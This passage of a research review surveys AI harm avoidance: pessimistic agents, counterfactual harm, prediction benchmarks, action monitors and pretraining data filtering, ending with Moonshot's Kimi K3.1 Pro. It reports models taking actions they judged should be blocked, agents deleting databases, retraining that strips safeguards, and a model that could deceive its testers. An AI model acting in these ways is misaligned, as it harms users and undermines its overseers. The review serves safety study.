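Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent to avoid harms that nobody has thought of. The agent assigns probabilities to many world models. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case performance across them. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might get much more reward than its own cautious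 plan would.

Their main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / *w*

where *w* is the probability that the agent initially gives to a particular pessimistic model. The proof constructs this model as follows.

1. Take the true model of the world and copy it, with one change: if the event ever happens, all later rewards are zero.
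2. Until the event happens, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other.
3. If β is high enough, the pessimistic copy is therefore very likely to stay among the models that the agent considers.
4. In that model, any plan that starts by causing the event is worth nothing. The agent chooses another plan or, if every plan is worth nothing in its worst case, asks the mentor.

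If *w* is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 gives a probability of at least 99 per cent. A farmer who reasoned this way, in a district where nobody had pumped at the boundary, would not pump there, even without knowing about the water. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent is also very unlikely to see causing a new event as a useful means to reward, so the same caution removes deliberate exploitation.

The theorem protects only against unprecedented events. If the mentor has pumped heavily in the past, heavy pumping has a precedent, and the neighbour can go on losing 20 a season. Most everyday side effects, like car exhaust, also have precedents. The agent also avoids harmless new things until the mentor tries them. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but Cohen and Hutter give no figure for how long this takes.

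The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. This assumption is harmless if the models include every world that a computer program could simulate, but no practical machine could work with such a list. The assumption is weaker than it sounds because a world model here predicts only what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. A farmer whose records never mention her neighbour's well can have a true model that leaves the well out. But the dangerous event must be something that a program could recognise from her actions and observations. If the neighbour moves his well without her seeing it, pumping that used to be harmless can start to harm him, and the theorem doesn't help because the pumping has a precedent.

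### When the cause of harm changes

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, prove that changes in the world can lead a wide class of agents to choose harmful actions. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent, so the survival rate is the same. An agent that considers only survival rates can't choose between them. Doctors prefer the first treatment because the second kills some patients who would have lived without it.

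Their definition captures this preference by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, here no treatment:

harm of an action = E[ max(0, utility under the default − actual utility) ]

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the first treatment does no harm and the second does 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Each treatment's score is the agent's utility minus λ times the harm, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. With λ = 1 the treatments score 0.8 and 0.7, so the agent picks the first.

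A designer could get the same result without any reasoning about what would have happened by scoring a death after the second treatment as −1, but only while the second treatment is the one that kills. The second treatment then scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the agent avoids it. Suppose a manufacturing change swaps the two drugs' properties, so that the first now kills and the second is harmless. The survival rates are still 80 per cent each, so both treatments score the same as before, and the agent keeps choosing the first even after retraining.

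The theorem covers every "factual" objective, meaning one that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. For any such objective, some change in how actions produce outcomes will make the agent's best policy needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains. Harm is needless if another action would have been at least as good for the person and less harmful. The theorem requires only that the person's preferences depend on outcomes and that there are at least two actions besides the default. Richens, Beard and Thompson point out that feedback from people doesn't solve the problem, since it only produces another factual objective. The theorem therefore applies to learned penalties too.

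Some change of this kind always exists, but the theorem doesn't show that it is likely. It also doesn't directly cover quantilizers, which don't maximise their objective, though a similar change can weaken them. For example, if the careful doctor hasn't noticed the swap and still prescribes the first drug, the baseline's harm rises from 0 to 0.1. With *q* = 0.1 the limit becomes 1, so it no longer constrains the harm.

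General caution is no substitute either. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an uncertain return averaging $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that dislikes risk never makes the trade, and if it dislikes risk enough, it cancels her investment. It can't tell losses it causes from losses that would have happened anyway.

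Calculating harm is useful in practice. Richens, Beard and Thompson did so with a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole, learned from clinical trials. With λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Lowering the dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing benefit by only 2 per cent.

It also requires a lot of knowledge. No trial can show whether a patient who died would have lived untreated, so outcome statistics alone don't determine the harm. In the two-treatment example, the survival rates are consistent with any harm between 0 and 0.2 for either drug. The agent has to know how the drugs work or else use the upper limit. An agent unaware of a channel can't make the comparison at all.

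People also disagree about how to define harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts two accounts. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms someone who would have been better off without it. On the causal account, the decision must be a cause of the harm. The accounts can differ when harm has several possible sources. If another farm would have drained the neighbour's well anyway, the farmer's pump still drained it, but he would have been no better off had she pumped moderately.

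### What language models foresee

Agents built on language models are trained on a lot of text about what commands do, so they may foresee side effects that nobody has pointed out. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on searches in MongoDB, a widely used database. A program there uses a search filter to select the records it will delete. The researchers showed each model a collection of about eight records and a filter, and asked which records the filter would match. They designed the 300 questions around known traps. For example, a filter for values "greater than null" looks as if it should find every record that isn't empty, but it finds nothing.

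| Model | Questions answered exactly right | Errors on its own 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1% | 11 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 72.3% | wrote none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 31 |

The last column comes from questions the models wrote themselves, so a model can write a valid command and still fail to predict what it will do. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini were wrong, they usually predicted that the filter would match too many records, which would cause a false alarm before a deletion. Claude more often predicted too few, so a deletion would destroy records it had not expected to match.

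Some of this ignorance is easy to correct. A one-page list of rules improved Gemini's score to 95.3 per cent and DeepSeek's to 93.3 per cent, but it didn't help GPT-5.5. The questions are deliberately difficult, so the error rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

An agent that can predict harm won't necessarily avoid it. In *Under the Influence* (2026), agents received advice that could be helpful or harmful. When the researchers asked them to estimate the value of following the advice before seeing the result, all the models could tell good advice from bad. Harmful advice still tended to sway them, which the researchers attribute to naive trust.

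Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, examined three open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, to find the cause of a similar gap. They gave each model the same office scenario in two forms, asking it either to judge whether a proposed action broke the rules or to choose its next action. Sometimes a model judged that the action should be blocked and still preferred to take it. The models still had the information while choosing, since a simple detector trained on their internal states during judgement could also pick out forbidden actions then. When the researchers altered those internal states, changes that pushed the judgement firmly towards "block" had only 1 to 4 per cent as much effect on the action as changes made directly to the action. The models had between 24 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems,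 so the gap may differ there.

A cautious rule can partly make up for missing foresight. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the test of unauthorised changes in office tasks, also instructed three models to get confirmation before acting. Unauthorised changes fell by 52 to 71 per cent, but task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Requiring the models to preview each change in a fixed format reduced task completion less, but it clearly helped only one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came last in the MongoDB test, had the lowest rate of unauthorised changes of the 11 models in this one, at 5.5 per cent. The two tests measure different things, but the contrast suggests that a model can be careful without being good at predicting consequences.

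### Leaving the knowledge with a person or a monitor

If an agent can't predict a harm, something else may be able to. The simplest monitor for a database is the database itself, which can list the records that a filter matches before anything deletes them. With access to this tool, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 answered every question correctly in the MongoDB test, and DeepSeek's model reached 99.7 per cent. Gemini reached only 92.1 per cent because it often altered the filter before running it, so the results were for a different filter. The researchers recommend running the original filter and returning the result unchanged. This method works only if a program can work out an action's effects in advance, which is possible for a deletion but not for a post that might change somebody's opinions.

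A person can also supply the missing knowledge through environment shaping. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein asked people whether they were willing to make small changes to an agent's surroundings, and their experiments show that such changes can reduce side effects without preventing the agent from finishing its task. But a person who shares the agent's mistake, as Grigorev did, can't help this way.

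Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who would never stumble into a disastrous sequence of actions alone may still fail to recognise it in someone else's plan. For example, an experienced engineer who has never lost a database may approve a ten-step plan that deletes one. A person may therefore give better protection by supplying a quantilizer's baseline than by acting as the last check on a maximiser's proposals.

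A separate AI could check every proposal, and its verdict could block the action directly, which avoids the gap between judgement and action inside a single model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves a limit on the risk that remains. The monitor keeps a list of theories about the world, gives each a prior probability, and updates these as evidence arrives. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment and for every proposed action:

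true probability of harm ≤ max over theories *i* of [ P(*i* | evidence) × P(harm | *i*) ] / (δ × prior probability of the true theory)

Suppose δ is 0.05 and the true theory started with a probability of 0.02, so the denominator is 0.001. To keep the limit on harm at or below 1 per cent, the monitor must block any action for which the product in the brackets exceeds 0.00001. It must then block an action if a theory with a probability of one in ten thousand, given the evidence, predicts more than a 10 per cent chance of harm. The monitor will therefore stop many harmless actions, especially before it has enough evidence to rule out the theories that predict the most harm. If the true theory isn't on the monitor's list, that theory's prior probability is zero and the formula sets no limit.

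## Whether knowledge for recognising harm can be separated from knowledge for causing it

Some software for designing medicines combines a program that proposes molecules with a predictor that estimates how toxic each one would be. The predictor marks down the dangerous ones, which steers the search towards substances that are safe to take. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that when they reversed the marking, the same predictor steered the search towards toxic molecules. The software proposed a great many, none of which the researchers made.

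In simplified form, the search gives each molecule the score

score = predicted benefit − λ × predicted toxicity

The search avoids toxic molecules when λ is positive and selects them when λ is negative. Both searches use the same predictor, so removing the knowledge needed to find toxic molecules would also remove the knowledge needed to avoid them. Kumar and Garrabrant feared that a programmer might accidentally flip such a sign in a system that models people, and Urbina and colleagues showed that flipping one on purpose takes little work.

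Anything that recognises harm can help to find it, because a searcher can keep proposing things until the recogniser flags one. If a fraction *r* of the proposals is harmful, this takes about 1/*r* tries on average, or about a thousand when one proposal in a thousand is harmful. If the harmful thing is a long, exact sequence of steps that turns up once in a trillion proposals, the recogniser is of little use to the searcher unless it also shows which proposals come close. The toxicity predictor scored every molecule, so it could guide the search at each step.

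Avoiding a harm often requires less detailed knowledge than exploiting it. Suppose the water engineer tells the farmer only that heavy pumping and pumping at the boundary hurt somebody, and by how much. He doesn't mention the neighbour's well or the cheap land. A considerate farmer now pumps moderately, but a selfish one has learned nothing she can profit from, so she still compares 10, 11 and 8 and pumps heavily.

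| What the engineer tells her | Neighbour's loss if she is considerate | Neighbour's loss if she is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Only which kinds of pumping do harm | 0 | 20 |
| Everything | 0 | 50 |

The bare warning is at least as good for the neighbour as either alternative, however likely the person who might pump is to be considerate. But once that person knows that pumping at the boundary hurts somebody, she can find out who by asking who lives there. The warning therefore works only as long as the rest of the knowledge is hard to get.

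Makers of language models face the engineer's choice when they select training text. Experiments with data filtering, which removes text on a topic before training, have produced seemingly contradictory results, and much of the difference depends on what the researchers removed.

### Removing toxic text

The oldest of these experiments concern toxic (abusive or hateful) text. In 2023, researchers trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on web text, after removing the documents that an automatic classifier rated most toxic. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later extended this work.

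The 2023 researchers measured how readily each model produced toxic text and how well it recognised it. To test production, they asked each model to continue each prompt 25 times and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic. To test recognition, they trained each model a little further on labelled examples and measured how reliably it rated a toxic example as more toxic than a harmless one, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. They used four sets of examples, and the table gives results for the hardest.

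| Text removed | Toxic continuations of harmless prompts | Toxic continuations of toxic prompts | Recognition of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 84.6% | 84.2 |
| The most toxic 39 per cent | 19.8% | 55.0% | 75.6 |
| The least toxic 8 per cent | 49.6% | 87.8% | 85.7 |

Heavy filtering halved the toxic replies to harmless prompts but also made the model worse at recognising toxicity. On the other three sets, recognition fell by between 0.9 and 6.9 points. Training on 39 per cent less text might make a model worse at many things, which could explain some of the drop. But the loss of text can't explain the last row, where the researchers removed the least toxic text and recognition improved on all four sets.

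Li and colleagues asked whether a model that recognises harm better is also easier to control. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, an openly documented model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text. They then added different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for its unrestrained discussions, so that it made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. The clean text stayed the same, so any difference came from the added posts. They trained each mixture twice, from different random starting points.

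They expected the added posts to help because of how a network stores concepts. A network represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other concept, where 0 means none and 1 means that the two share a direction. For *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the largest overlap anywhere in the network is at least

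√( (*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*) )

In a tiny test network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the lower limit on entanglement is 0.43, but the measured value was about 0.8 for ordinary concepts. A concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than ordinary ones, and its entanglement fell towards the average as Li and colleagues added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in a model's training text, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, in which case pushing the model away from toxicity would damage those concepts too.

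Li and colleagues did push their models in this way. For each of Olmo's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between words, they trained a simple detector to tell toxic from harmless text. While the model was writing, they shifted the activity of 30 heads with accurate detectors away from the toxic direction, a method called steering. An automatic service rated, from 0 to 100, the toxicity of what the model wrote in response to Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups. They also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

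| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10 per cent toxic | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10 per cent toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10 per cent toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model that had read 4chan was the more toxic of the two. With strong steering it was far less toxic than the other model, at 2.6 against 19.8, but its general ability suffered. A loss of 2.60 means that a model is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones. A loss of 2.88 corresponds to 18 equally likely choices, and 3.23 to 25. The strongest support for Li and colleagues comes from comparing the 4chan model under weak steering with the other model under strong steering. The 4chan model was both less toxic (16.3 against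 19.8) and better at ordinary text (2.65 against 2.88).

Steering worked best with ten per cent 4chan text. With more, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. The benefit of the 4chan text also depended on the method of control. Further training on examples of good answers left little difference between the models, lowering toxicity to 39.3 in the clean model and 37.6 in the one trained with 4chan text. Training on people's preferences between answers lowered it to 38.9 and 27.5 respectively.

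Li and colleagues' detectors find a direction that represents toxicity, and moving along it one way makes the text politer. Moving the other way would presumably make it more abusive, although they didn't test this. The model trained on 4chan data is easier to control for anyone with access to its internals, whatever their aim, and in this respect it resembles the toxicity predictor.

### Rewriting harmful text

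In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried an approach between removing harmful text and leaving it unchanged. They rated web documents for harm from 0 (safe) to 5 (worst) and had a language model rewrite those rated 1 to 3 to explain what was wrong or sensitive about the content. In one example, a bare web page showing a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. For documents rated 4 and 5, they wrote dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why, then turned the dialogues into essays on the ethics involved.

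They trained several 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on a different mixture, and then gave all of them ordinary safety training. The models they compared were then about equally good at refusing harmful requests. Next they trained the models on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to harm but often weaken a model's refusals, and counted how many harmful requests succeeded.

| Text in the original training | Harmful requests that succeeded afterwards |
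|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added as well | 25.1% |
| Ethical essays added as well | 20.0% |

The model trained only on safe documents did worst. Maini and colleagues suggest that it hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because its training data contained none. The gap between the first two rows is 5 points, which is modest for a comparison between two small models, and restricting the training data to documents rated 0 also removed a good deal of ordinary information. The improvement further down the table is larger.

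One more measure lowered the figure to about 8 per cent. During the original training, Maini and colleagues scattered a warning marker through unsafe passages, so that the model learned to associate it with harmful content. When the finished model writes, a program considers several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. The model's ability to predict harmful text is thus used to avoid producing it. Adding the marker only in later training worked much less well, with the figure at about 30 per cent.

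The rewriting leaves the facts in place and tells the model what people think of them. The piano-playing tenant lacks this second kind of information when she knows that her neighbour hears every note but not that the neighbour minds. The rewriting therefore helps an agent that would behave well if it understood, but it does not stop someone who wants the facts for a bad purpose.

### Removing specialised knowledge

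Filtering has worked much better against that second kind of risk. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They were concerned with open-weight models because, once people have downloaded such a model, its maker can't withdraw it or watch how they use it, and a user can undo most safety training with a little more training. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of such retraining, and often sooner.

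O'Brien and colleagues collected a list of technical terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the total. A milder filter passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which classified each one as keep or remove based on its whole text. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining documents.

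O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but aren't dangerous themselves. Someone who knows no biology can get 46 per cent of these four-option questions right by always picking the longest answer, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their general knowledge was as good as the unfiltered model's.

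The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, but these models still did much worse than the unfiltered one. The researchers had also treated an unfiltered model with "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Training that model on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored much of what it had seemed to lose, while the filtered models gained nothing from the articles. This suggests that treating a finished model only hides its knowledge, while filtering prevents a model from learning it.

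O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this gives. Anyone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can probably run several thousand more, and their own attack took 17 hours on two processors. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training text, since the test and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

The protection also fails when someone gives a filtered model the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and asked them with and without the summary. Given the summary, the filtered models answered well, because they lacked the facts but could still read and reason. An agent that can search the web may find the missing knowledge itself. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the summaries, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted most attacks better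 than models with only one of them. But no model resisted an attack that combined retraining with the summaries.

A single document can therefore make an unaware agent of this kind aware. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness matters less than it seems for information that is easy to find, because a person with a search engine could read it without the model. Companies that keep their models on their own computers could even make use of it, by giving the model the missing documents when it works for trusted users and withholding them from everybody else. The same arrangement could help the model avoid harm if a program gave it a warning whenever a task came near a known danger, although nobody in these experiments tried that.

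The researchers also tried to teach the model falsehoods by having another AI rewrite the scientific documents with errors and mixing the altered versions into the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and the model's score on the test often went up. They suspect that text that merely sounded like biology made the model better at guessing the answers.

### Refusing a subject without understanding it

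O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether a filtered model can recognise a dangerous request. They did not train the models to follow instructions, so the question of refusal did not arise. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They wanted models that knew biology but not the neighbouring field of medicine.

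If a farming article contains one sentence about a disease, a filter that works on whole documents has to discard the article or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford therefore trained a classifier that marks individual tokens as medical or not. Their loss masking method keeps the marked tokens in the model's input but never trains the model to predict them. Their removal method also skips that training, but replaces each marked token with a placeholder.

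Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. An unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as badly as the largest model with removal, and about 1/30 to match document filtering. On two medical examinations, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities stayed about the same, while their biology scores fell slightly. Filtered models also took longer to retrain than models whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after training, and with removal they needed 13 times as many tokens.

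Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to refuse common health questions but answer ordinary requests, and tested them on new questions of both kinds.

| How the researchers filtered the training text | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | Baseline | Few |
| Token removal | Twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the baseline | Few |
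| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Many |

The model that knew least about medicine learned best to refuse medical questions, which is the opposite of what the experiments with toxic text would suggest. The model trained on data from which whole documents had been filtered refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

To find an explanation, Rathi and Radford trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity. Detectors trained on filtered models could tell medical words from other words nearly as well as those trained on unfiltered models, and the gap closed as the models grew. But the filtered models' detectors were clearly worse at telling words in neurology papers from words in infectious disease papers. Rathi and Radford conclude that a filtered model probably separates words it was trained on from words it wasn't, and so represents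 different areas of medicine similarly.

A model that recognises a question only as unfamiliar can refuse it but can't judge whether it is dangerous. Suppose a removed field prompts 1,000 questions, of which ten are dangerous. A model that refuses every unfamiliar question turns away all ten, along with 990 from people who had good reasons to ask. It behaves like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which avoids anything unprecedented without identifying a particular harm. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several topics within a removed field and is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses.

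The filtered models also show how ignorance causes accidents. Before Rathi and Radford trained them to refuse, they answered health questions anyway, often with nonsense. One called bone cysts a type of bacteria. That error is easy to spot, but another answer said in fluent English that dry lips can be a sign of cancer or heart disease, which would frighten somebody who believed it. A model with no medical knowledge can't deliberately poison anyone or recognise that its advice is dangerous. Refusal training covers this gap for direct questions, but it might not help with a recipe or cleaning schedule that involves a medical risk, since nothing in the request would look strange.

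### Precise knowledge and general propensity

O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation for why filtering worked for biology and backfired for toxic text. They suggest that some unwanted behaviour depends on knowledge, meaning precise facts that a model can learn only from a small part of its training text. Other behaviour comes from a propensity, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, which doesn't require precise facts. Somebody who has never read a hateful forum still knows the words for an insult and can work out how to put them together.

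Rathi and Radford's explanation is consistent with this one. A model can recognise text from a removed field simply because the words are unfamiliar. Toxic text can consist of familiar words, so the model has to learn from examples which combinations are toxic. If a filter removes those examples, the model still learns the words but not how to recognise the toxic combinations.

| | Specialised knowledge | General propensity |
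|---|---|---|
| Example | Facts from a technical field | Writing abuse |
| What it needs | Exact information found in few documents | Ordinary words and habits found everywhere |
| Effect of filtering on the ability to do harm | The ability is hard to regain, unless somebody supplies the facts | The model does it less often but still can |
| Effect on recognition | The model can notice an unfamiliar field but not make distinctions inside it | Recognition gets worse |

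On this account, the two kinds of knowledge are easier to separate when causing the harm requires more exact detail. Spreading a disease takes much more detailed knowledge than recognising that it is dangerous, so a filter can remove the detail and keep the warning. But someone who knows that a remark is cruel already knows almost everything needed to make it.

O'Brien and colleagues call this speculation, and the evidence behind it comes from experiments that differ in almost every respect. The toxicity models had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the biology models had 6.9 billion. One group measured abuse, another measured answers to test questions and a third measured refusals. O'Brien and colleagues did run some of their own attacks on versions of Maini and colleagues' filtered model, which didn't consistently resist retraining better than an unfiltered one. This supports the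 distinction, but a proper test would filter the same model's training data for a technical field and, separately, for a propensity, remove the same share of text each time, and measure how well each resulting model could recognise harm and cause it.

Such a test might also show that the distinction is a matter of degree. Defrauding somebody takes both technical knowledge of banks and documents and a talent for sounding trustworthy. The argument for building AI without human models runs into the same difficulty. Information about how people think and react is spread through nearly everything people write, so it seems more like the words for an insult than the contents of a specialised journal. Rathi and Radford suggest a narrower target, which is writing about how researchers test and monitor AI systems. A model that had never read such writing might be worse at deceiving the people who check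 it. They expect their results to extend to this case but didn't test it. But the same writing might help a model explain to its makers how their tests could fail.

Nobody has tested filtering on an agent that takes actions. In these experiments a model answers a question, continues a text or refuses, so any harm comes from what it writes. The coding agents that deleted databases did harm through the effects of their commands, which they needed to foresee. A filter that removed text about destroying data would also remove the warnings, accident reports and advice on backups that teach a model which commands are destructive. The question that bears most directly on the choice between ignorance and knowledge is whether a model filtered in this way would delete more databases by accident, and it would not be expensive to answer. A researcher could train two models on the same text, with and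 without the filter, give both the small projects that Zhong and colleagues used, and count how often each destroys data.

The other large uncertainty is whether filtering will still work on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend might reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from a handful of examples that a user provides. It might also deduce what the filter removed. They add that such a model would have to do much of this reasoning step by step, which would give a separate monitor more reasoning to inspect. They recommend tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

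Filtering also depends on an accurate classifier. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels to imitate a less accurate one, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks at all suspicious, and a large model will still learn most of what it needs from the rest. But this widens the gap in the model's knowledge to include more harmless material, including whatever the model would have used to judge borderline cases.

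### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model to which it had applied some of these ideas. The model's predecessor had 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models. Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's parameters by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's ability to attack computer systems amid growing fear that AI would speed up hacking. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot cut hacking material from the training data.

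Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the parameters. Maier adds that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until then.

The filter may have left much of the skill in place, because Moonshot probably applied it late in the model's training. According to Maier, the new model is built on the same base as the old one and differs mainly in the later stages of its training. If so, the base model had already been trained on whatever the web contains about hacking, and Moonshot filtered only the data that came afterwards. Both O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford filtered from the beginning of training, which is why so little knowledge was left to recover in their models.

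Hacking is also closely related to programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, and somebody who understands how a program works already knows most of what they need to understand how it breaks. A filter can remove descriptions of known attacks, but a model that reads code well can find weaknesses without them. In this respect, hacking skill is more like reasoning, which O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models kept, than like a list of facts.

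A test of writing exploits measures only the ability to attack. A defender needs to find the same flaw, and often writes an exploit to prove that it is real before repairing it. Moonshot's filter may have made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at defence by about as much as it made it worse at attack, or it may have removed material that only attackers need. Finding out would require testing the versions with and without the filter on both writing exploits and repairing flaws, and comparing how far each score fell. If the repair score fell by much less, the result would be the first good evidence from a leading model that a developer can remove some of the knowledge for causing harm and leave the knowledge for preventing it.

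The question matters in practice because Moonshot can't rely on the model to refuse. American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, and NIST, the American standards agency, reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated break-in to a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Once the parameters of its successor are public, anybody with enough computing power can also try to train the missing skill back in. Much of the necessary knowledge is probably still there, based on Maier's account of how Moonshot built the model.
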